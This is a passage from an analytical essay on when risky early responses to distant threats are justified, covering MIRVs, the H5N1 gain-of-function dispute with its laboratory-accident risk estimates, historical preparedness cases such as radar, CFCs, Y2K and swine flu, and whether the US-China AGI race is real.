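If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 200 missiles and aim two warheads at each of the victim's 1,000 silos. The chance that both warheads fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the attack destroys 910 silos. The attacker has 800 missiles left, with 8,000 warheads, against the victim's 90 missiles. (This assumes that the first explosion does not wreck the second warhead on its way in, though that was a real possibility.) Each missile is also a more valuable target, because destroying it removes ten warheads. Both sides therefore have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

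The Soviet Union eventually had 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, enough to aim almost three warheads at every American silo. Paul Nitze, who had described the advantages of MIRVs to Congress as an official in 1967, became one of the most prominent people warning of this danger in the late 1970s. President Carter proposed hiding 200 new missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert, but his successor dropped the plan.

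The danger to the silos did not threaten American deterrence as a whole, because the Soviet Union could not find the submarines. One analysis in *The Origin of MIRV* suggests that by the 1980s five out of six American missile warheads able to reach the Soviet Union would have been at sea.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon, concluded in 1972 that officials could not have stopped MIRVs, because so many separate projects were contributing that engineers would have found a way round any obstacle. *The Origin of MIRV* replies that although engineers supply the means, governments decide what to deploy. It points out that Soviet engineers released a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite during their early Venus missions, but the Soviet Union did not turn this technique into a MIRV for more than a decade.

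Service rivalry affected what people claimed to believe. The Army had given low estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960, when high ones would have helped the Air Force. In 1967 it argued that the Tallinn system might be a missile defence, and the Army would have run any American system of that kind. But rivalry does not explain McNamara's choice, since he was using MIRVs to resist both services.

Defenders of MIRVs make a stronger case. Nobody could be certain in 1964 that Tallinn was harmless, and a Soviet Union that believed it could block American missiles might have taken greater risks. Buchonnet also mentions the theory that MIRVs led to the 1972 treaty by making missile defence look hopeless. If so, they helped prevent the nationwide defence they were supposed to defeat, and *a*, the effect of the response on the chance of the problem, was negative. The theory may well be partly true,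 though Soviet leaders were already cutting back the missile defences around Moscow before the United States deployed any MIRVs. It is also a better argument for developing MIRVs than for keeping them after 1972.

It is uncertain how far American MIRVs caused the Soviet ones. Even Buchonnet thought they had probably helped escalate the arms race. But the Soviet Union had long wanted to be able to destroy missiles in their silos, and by 1969 it was testing an ICBM with three warheads. According to Time's *Busload of Megatons*, President Nixon said that year that these warheads fell in a pattern matching the layout of Minuteman silos. But he was trying to win votes for an American missile defence, and his defence secretary did not think the Soviet Union could yet aim the warheads separately.

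The Soviet Union did not flight-test true MIRVs until 1973, so American restraint in the late 1960s would have left several years to negotiate a ban, though the negotiations might have failed. American fear of a nationwide Soviet missile defence was therefore more responsible for losing that opportunity than for the Soviet missiles themselves. The Air Force's long list of targets also contributed to the loss.

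## Is making a dangerous virus a justified way to prepare for a pandemic?

Preparing for an arms race is dangerous because a rival may react, but a virus that scientists made to study the next pandemic could cause that pandemic if it escaped, even with no rival involved. The amount by which a response raises the chance of the problem, *a*, is also somewhat easier to study here than it was in the cold war. It depends largely on accidents, which leave records, rather than on a foreign government's private intentions.

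The best-known case concerns H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which get flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin.

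According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both teams wanted to find genetic markers of spread among mammals, so that health officials could look for them in wild viruses. Supporters also hoped that the results would help vaccine makers prepare. H5N1 had been infecting people for over a decade without starting a pandemic, and the experiments would show whether the danger was real. In Nordmann's terms, the teams were trying to replace an "if" with evidence. They partly succeeded by showing that the virus could become airborne in a mammal, but they could not show how likely this was to happen in nature or whether the same virus would spread between people.

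Making a dangerous virus is a type of gain-of-function research, which is any work that gives an organism a new ability. Most of this research is harmless. The dispute is about potential pandemic pathogens, which would spread easily between people and make them seriously ill, and to which few people would be immune.

A US biosecurity advisory board asked the teams to hold back details that might help someone make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The board eventually supported full publication of revised papers, which appeared in 2012.

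### Could safer research do the same job?

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that safer research would do more for public health. They started from the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Under the code, the risk of an experiment must not exceed the importance of the problem it addresses, and there must be no other way to get the results. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, the critics acknowledge that the code covers research on human subjects. But its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to people who could die in a pandemic without having agreed to take part in an experiment.

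Researchers can model viral proteins on a computer, test single proteins without making a whole virus, or compare the genes of bird flu and human flu. They can also experiment with seasonal strains to which most people have some immunity. Lipsitch and Galvani add that these methods are usually cheaper, so researchers can examine many more variants. The two concede that a full understanding of how flu spreads will require work with whole viruses. But the public wants fewer deaths from flu, and a universal vaccine, which would protect against many strains, could achieve that without anyone predicting which strain comes next.

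They also doubted that genetic markers would help much with surveillance. A mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes, and mutations that mattered in the ferret experiments did not have the same effect in some newer H5N1 strains. Surveillance was also slow. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly dangerous bird flu, almost all of them H5N1. A major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences in that time, and most were over eight months old when they became available. Even a clear warning might achieve little. Another bird flu, H7N9, was already infecting people in China and had spread through the air between ferrets, yet most of the country's live bird markets stayed open.

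Defenders can rightly answer that surveillance should be faster and that markers would then be more useful, but this suggests improving surveillance before making more viruses.

### From an accident to a death toll

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the danger by multiplying an accident rate, a chance of spread and a death toll.

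One estimate of the risk uses accident reports from American laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010, four people caught infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The reports covered the equivalent of 2,044 laboratories working for one year, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models of flu outbreaks, the chance that one infected worker would start a wider outbreak was between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by this chance gives a chance of between 0.01% and about 0.1% that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year.

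Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people would fall ill, as in past pandemics, and that 1% to 60% of those would die. This gives roughly 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying the low death toll by the low estimate of the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, and the high toll by the high estimate, gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. These are the corrected figures from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel*.

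The chance of an accident also grows with the number of laboratories and how long they work. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one. A programme that large is realistic, since *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working on airborne versions of dangerous bird flu in 2017.

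The top of the range is hard to believe. It assumes that the virus would spread like ordinary pandemic flu and still kill 60% of those who fell ill, but the 60% comes from patients ill enough for doctors to test them. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) notes that American laboratories of all levels reported 11 infections in those seven years, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. But none involved a virus, so they are poor evidence about flu for either side.

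Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that an average laboratory's record is a poor guide to the risk in his own, where trained staff worked in pairs and handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets. The American reports recorded no viral infections in 70,000 person-years, so he took the rate to be below one per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's equipment and training, then reduced it by 65% because his staff were vaccinated and by a further 80% because they would take antiviral drugs after any exposure. For a laboratory with ten staff, this gives less than one infection every million years.

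He then divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated person would give off less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would limit that person to at most one contact, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
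| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Chance of an infection that spreads, per laboratory-year | about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million-fold |

The chance of spread explains the largest part of the difference, mainly because of the two divisions by 100. Both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that many laboratory infections have no known cause. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of the secure area because they mistakenly thought it was safe. Airtight cabinets and a quarantine plan in one laboratory don't protect a worker in another who handles the material unknowingly. Lipsitch and Inglesby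 also estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs would make a patient five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.

They object to his accident rate because, even if nobody has caught a virus in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is close to their own figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that a risk assessment should give some credit for better safeguards. If they are right about the accident rate, but safeguards like those in Rotterdam stop 99% of the outbreaks that would otherwise follow, the expected toll would fall to between 20 and 16,000 deaths per laboratory-year. Even 20 expected deaths per laboratory-year would need a large benefit to justify them.

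### The commissioned assessment

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, analysed the risks and benefits of this kind of research for the American government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. The lower figure is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's highest estimate for his own laboratory, and there are too few American laboratories to explain the gap. Gryphon's range overlaps with the critics' estimate for a single laboratory, though it extends lower.

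Gryphon also concluded that deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubles the estimate, then multiplies it by four, assuming that three quarters of the research happens outside the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year worldwide.

Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3.3% a year. If a pandemic from a laboratory would be as bad as a natural one, the formula for weighing a risky response implies that the research would have to prevent between about 0.5% and 19% of the harm from pandemics to make up for the ones it might cause. A modest improvement in vaccines might be enough to prevent 0.5%, but to prevent 19% the research would have to be one of the most useful public health programmes in the world. If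 safer research could prevent the same harm, preventing it would not count in favour of the dangerous research.

### What has the work contributed?

The defenders' best evidence comes from surveillance. CDC specialists have said that they sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret experiments had identified. They also said that markers in H7N9 samples from patients gave early evidence of an immediate pandemic threat. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody knows whether using the results this way led to better decisions, because nobody knows whether the strains that officials singled out were more dangerous than others. They add that the 2009 pandemic flu, which killed at least 100,000 people, lacked a mutation that CDC specialists treat as an important warning sign. Officials who relied on that marker could have dismissed the virus.

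Belser, Barclay and colleagues note in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments* that the CDC and the World Health Organization both consider spread between ferrets when they assess the pandemic risk of an animal flu. Buhnerkempe and Gostic compared 240 results from ferrets and people and found ferrets a useful but imprecise guide. These findings are good evidence for testing wild viruses in ferrets, which Lipsitch and Galvani do not oppose, but weaker evidence for making new viruses.

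Fouchier's claim that his virus was adapted to ferrets also weakens the case for the research. In 2011 he had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If such viruses usually turn out to be mild in people, the risk is lower, but so is the value of the markers. Lipsitch and Inglesby imagine that only one in four ferret-adapted strains is dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, but officials acting on the markers would be responding to a mild strain three times out of four. Fouchier replies that animal experiments can teach scientists how viruses become airborne, even if the results need checking before anyone applies them to people. That is a reasonable defence of the research as basic science, but officials need to know which viruses threaten people.

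The evidence that the experiments help with vaccines is weaker. Supporters say the experiments help specialists choose which flu strains to prepare vaccines against. Lipsitch and Galvani answer that developers have made many vaccines without knowing in detail what makes a virus spread, and that a strain made in a laboratory may not match the one that eventually emerges. The experiments provided some proof that H5N1 could become airborne in mammals, but that only needed proving once, so it is a poor reason to keep making such viruses.

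### The American rules

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on potential pandemic pathogens, including the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of proposals to make such pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. The review did not cover viruses found in nature. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) criticized the review's secrecy and wanted the government to publish each review before the work began. A 2024 policy combined these rules with older ones on research that people could misuse.

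In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026 and supersedes those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The case for or against dangerous gain-of-function research does not depend on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about.

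It prohibits federal funding for research that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. If a project has only the potential for such an outcome, an independent body must confirm that the ban doesn't cover it before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for life sciences research for up to five years.

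In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the experiments, thinks it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). But the ban is not absolute, because under a footnote to the definition, officials are to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. They may therefore have to repeat much of the old argument about benefits when deciding what counts as dangerous.

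Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that specialists fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Some supporters of tighter regulation also worry that the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The vagueness could be expensive for institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. They must check all their research in the field, including work that nobody had thought risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

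Agencies have until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension remains in force until both are in place. NIH (2026) has proposed a separate biosafety policy covering all biological hazards, with comments open until 19 October. Better biosafety could lower the accident rate regardless of which experiments the government allows.

The ban applies only to federal money. The government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work, and it cannot forbid research that other countries pay for. Fouchier's work in Rotterdam had both American and European funding. Defenders can argue that if the experiments will happen anyway, they should happen in well-run laboratories under American inspection. Keith and colleagues made a similar case for geoengineering research, and this one has the same weakness. Lipsitch and Galvani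 point out that results published by the most careful laboratory also make it easier for a careless one to repeat the work.

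## Which early responses to distant threats turned out well?

People have sometimes prepared for threats long in advance and been right to. Defenders of early action can cite these cases to anyone who concludes from the missile gap alone that governments should ignore threats that are years away. Four of the best concern an enemy air force, a family of gases, asteroids and a fault in computer software.

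### Radar

In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In air exercises two years later, many bombers reached their targets without meeting a fighter. The Air Ministry then asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether a death ray could stop them. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it would need far too much power, but that radio waves bouncing off an aircraft might reveal its position. On 26 February 1935 the two men detected a bomber about eight miles away by picking up a BBC transmitter's signal reflected off it.

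When war began in September 1939, about twenty radar stations covered the coast. Their reports went by telephone to plotting rooms, where staff used them to direct pilots, who no longer had to waste fuel on patrols. In the summer of 1940, Fighter Command could therefore send its roughly 700 serviceable fighters where they were needed.

Germany had been building an air force in secret and announced it in March 1935. British planners greatly exaggerated what it could do. In 1937 they expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole Second World War. Radar was worth having despite this error, partly because it was cheap. The Treasury approved £60,000 for the first five stations.

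Radar stations also could not attack anyone, and German engineers were already developing their own radar, so the British work did not start a race. Britain prepared for the same threat by building bombers too, and Jervis's security dilemma applies to them much more than to the radar.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Each chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

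The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss caused by them, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. In 1979 the American National Academy of Sciences forecast that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 it lowered its forecast to 2–4%. The next year, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The cause was a set of reactions on icy clouds that none of the forecasts had included.

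Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making them by 1996 and gave poorer countries money and more time. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without these controls and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065. With the controls, the hole over Antarctica should close by about 2066.

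The forecasters were right about the danger but wrong about where and how fast it would appear. Acting on their theory was still reasonable because needless action would have been much easier to reverse than a harmful delay. Manufacturers could have gone back to CFCs within months if the chemistry had been wrong, whereas gases already released would stay in the air for decades if it was right. Many of the replacement gases warm the climate, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

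### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre wide could ruin harvests around the world, but one hits the earth only about once in half a million years. In 1998 NASA set out, at the request of Congress, to find 90% of the near-earth asteroids of that size within ten years. It announced in 2011 that it had passed the target, and that none of the asteroids found would hit the earth in the next century. A second target, for asteroids at least 140 metres wide, has gone less well, with fewer than half of them found by the 2020 deadline.

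The search for asteroids is a good example of creating option value, because it provides information about threats even though it cannot stop them. In February 2025, astronomers estimated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. A few more nights of observation lowered that estimate almost to zero, so nobody had to build anything to deflect the asteroid.

Deflecting asteroids is a riskier response than looking for them. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that any method able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto a collision course. They thought this misuse might be a greater danger than the asteroids themselves, and recommended searching first. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Few people objected,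 perhaps because aiming an asteroid at a country would take years and astronomers elsewhere would be able to see it.

### The software that did not fail

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of repairing them at about $300 billion worldwide, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) gives a figure approaching £400 billion, roughly twice as much.

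Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under the United Nations, credited millions of officials and technicians with averting significant disruption. In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin disagrees. He had argued beforehand that most organisations should fix faults as they appeared. He points out that schools, small businesses and countries that had done little to prepare came through well, including Italy and Russia, which governments had warned travellers to avoid.

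This comparison is the best evidence available, but it is weaker than it looks. The CFO notes that developing countries and Russia relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Unprepared users may also have benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed for everyone else. Some failures also went unreported. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the chairman of the Senate's Y2K committee said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to mention theirs. He had an interest in saying so, because his committee had just published a report subtitled "Crisis Averted".

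The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A software engineer who replied to Quiggin had found date faults in systems used by laboratories that test samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin accepts that repairing such faults was worthwhile. He objects to checking microwave ovens and to frightening small firms into hiring experts, and he reports that an official American review also thought small businesses had been right to wait for faults. Computerworld cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that the world overspent by about $70 billion, a large sum but less than a quarter of the lower estimate of total spending.

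### What a quiet outcome hides

One of Quiggin's readers complained that if people prepare for a disaster and nothing happens, journalists will call the preparation a waste of money. This is half of a selection problem, a distortion that arises when some cases are easier to see or remember than others. Successful prevention is easy to overlook because no disaster occurs, and people remember failed alarms as folly.

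Suppose governments act on 100 forecasts of disaster, 50 of which are correct, and their measures prevent 40 of the 50 disasters that would otherwise have happened. The public then sees 10 disasters and 90 quiet outcomes. Someone who counts every quiet outcome as a false alarm will conclude that 90% of the forecasts were wrong, when only half were.

Selection can also make early action look better than it was. Defenders cite radar because the war came and Britain survived it. They are less likely to cite the many worries that nobody acted on and that came to nothing, even though waiting was right in those cases. Researchers can avoid this problem by using evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as German production records, measurements of Antarctic ozone or the calculated orbit of an asteroid. The software repairs are still disputed largely because so little such evidence exists.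 Quiggin says that nobody has seriously evaluated them.

### The epidemic that never came

The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a false alarm that people remember. Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the officials who ran it, describe how it began in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a virus similar to the one then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate almost the whole population.

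Injections began on 1 October, though the virus had not spread beyond the base. According to Hour Detroit's *The Way It Was*, the government had vaccinated about 45 million people when it stopped the programme in mid-December. By then doctors had reported 54 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, among those vaccinated. The number eventually reached about 500, and 25 of those people died. Some would have fallen ill without the vaccine. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* quotes an official estimate of one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total.

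The decision in March is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have saved 50,000 lives in a new pandemic, a one in 2,000 chance of that pandemic would have been enough to outweigh 25 deaths, leaving aside the other costs. But by October, six months had passed without another outbreak. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. That would have avoided almost all the harm, but vaccination might have started too late, since the disease can cross a country in weeks.

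Officials could stop the vaccinations within weeks of the first reports because every injection was a separate decision and no rival was watching. But the halt had a drawback, because the government was still withholding flu vaccine when the next health secretary took office, and he had to decide in his first two weeks whether to release it, according to the introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's official study in *The Swine Flu Affair*.

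### A rival that really was cheating

Critics of anticipated races often recommend restraint, hoping that the other side will do the same. The United States tried this with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons.

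The Soviet Union was already planning to break the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee of the Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, with factories that could have made thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. The convention provided for no inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators had removed them from the British draft. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in October 1989. Anyone who had dismissed the programme in the 1970s as an invention of American hawks would have been badly wrong.

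It is harder to establish whether Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too, though they had some reason to. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Other parts of the government discovered this in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

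Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision, although the false messages arrived in the two years before it. According to a presentation published by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, none of the available Politburo papers mentions the deception and no informant had heard of it. The papers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ones Leitenberg used date from 1986 to 1992 and those from the time of the decision are still secret.

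Raymond Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, gives more weight to distrust. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, so the Soviet Union had to continue its own. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Military planners may well have believed the KGB. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had closed, and Leitenberg notes that they never found a site that could have housed a secret one.

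The programme's supporters had other motives. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics, a field that Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would ignore ten new drugs but fully support one weapon. Generals wanted a weapon that the West did not know about and could not defend against. The claim that the Americans were cheating therefore probably helped win support more than it decided the matter. Later documents are a poor guide to what anyone believed, because by then officials were lying about the programme to one another and to President Gorbachev (Hoffman 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*).

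If some Soviet leaders did believe it, their programme was a risky response to a problem that did not exist. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

American restraint on biological weapons did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back, but the United States lost little by it. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Europe and China were more exposed. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, but vaccines, detectors and inspections might have helped. Holding back alone would have been much riskier for a country with no other deterrent.

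### What separates the cases

| Response | Evidence when it began | Could people undo it? | Effect on rivals | Harm if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar | Germany was rearming | Yes | Little | A modest sum |
| First limits on CFCs | Good theory, no measured loss | Yes | None | The cost of substitutes |
| Asteroid search | Craters and known orbits | Yes | None | A modest sum |
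| Software repairs | A known fault with unknown effects | Yes, apart from the money spent | None | Billions of dollars |
| Swine flu vaccination | One outbreak at one base | The programme, but not the injuries | None | About 450 extra cases of a nerve disorder |
| Soviet biological weapons | Rumours and false reports | Only with difficulty | Could not deter while secret | Deaths from accidents, and the risk of an epidemic |

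The harm a response would do in a false alarm separates the successes from the failures better than the strength of the early evidence does. The first CFC bans rested on theory, while the swine flu programme began with a real virus in more than 200 soldiers. None of the four successful responses could have done anything like as much damage as the threat it was meant to meet. They are therefore good evidence for acting early but very weak evidence about risky responses, because they involved hardly any risk. A defender of risky responses can fairly reply that the planners in these cases were lucky to have a safe measure available, and that there may be no safe measure against some threats.

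Six cases cannot show which of the four features matter. Even if each feature were a simple yes or no, there would be sixteen possible combinations, most without an example. The features also tend to occur together, since a measure that threatens nobody is usually easy to abandon. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes the evidence for a German air threat look stronger than it did to the Treasury in 1935. A fair test would start from forecasts written down at the time, including those that governments ignored, and record how each turned out.

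## Is the race to superintelligence real, or are its planners creating it?

In 2024 several influential people in the United States wrote that their country and China were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, and that whoever built it first might dominate the world permanently. They proposed that the United States go faster. AGI could soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Going faster is a risky response because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want, and hurrying leaves less time to find out.

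Critics object that China may not be racing, and that an American sprint may persuade it to start. The downstream planners faced the same two objections.

### The case for racing

The best-known version is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thinks superintelligence would give a country a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the Chinese Communist Party will try hard to get it once it understands this. He also sees the technology's danger as a reason to race, because the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months on testing and still be first, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. In his view, it could then use its position to oversee an international safety regime.

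Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt several steps of this plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without first provoking China into war, and then intimidate or overthrow the government in Beijing without unacceptable harm. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger if the government said in advance how large a lead it needed and how it would use it, because otherwise the country in the lead can always find a reason to keep its lead rather than use it for safety.

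In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend. Hegseth's claim compares two risks, so it requires an estimate of both.

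These officials are describing different contests. The commission wanted to build AGI first. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. One of them, David Sacks, described a race for customers, in which winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Evidence that China isn't racing to AGI doesn't count against a race for customers, but such a race doesn't justify taking much risk with superintelligence.

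The political scientist Sarah Kreps wants speed for a different reason. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she says the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, because governments may then miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides similar expectations. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues against speed because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's case also depends on the race being open, but countries competing for a military advantage have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

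In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that people tend to run together:

1. An AI that gives one country a decisive advantage is possible.
2. It would be good for the United States to have it first.
3. The United States can build it soon enough to justify the effort.
4. Racing is still the best American option once rivals have reacted.

People usually argue about the fourth claim and take the others for granted. Advocates of racing commonly argue that China will race whatever the United States does. They are setting *a* to zero in the formula for weighing a risky response, where *a* is the amount by which the response raises the chance of the problem.

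### Who spread the story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, wrote in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three colleagues then traced how technology companies had used this idea in a 2026 study, *When the Chips Are Down*, and Transformer published an article based on their findings.

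In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful AI models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and asked for looser copyright rules, among other things.

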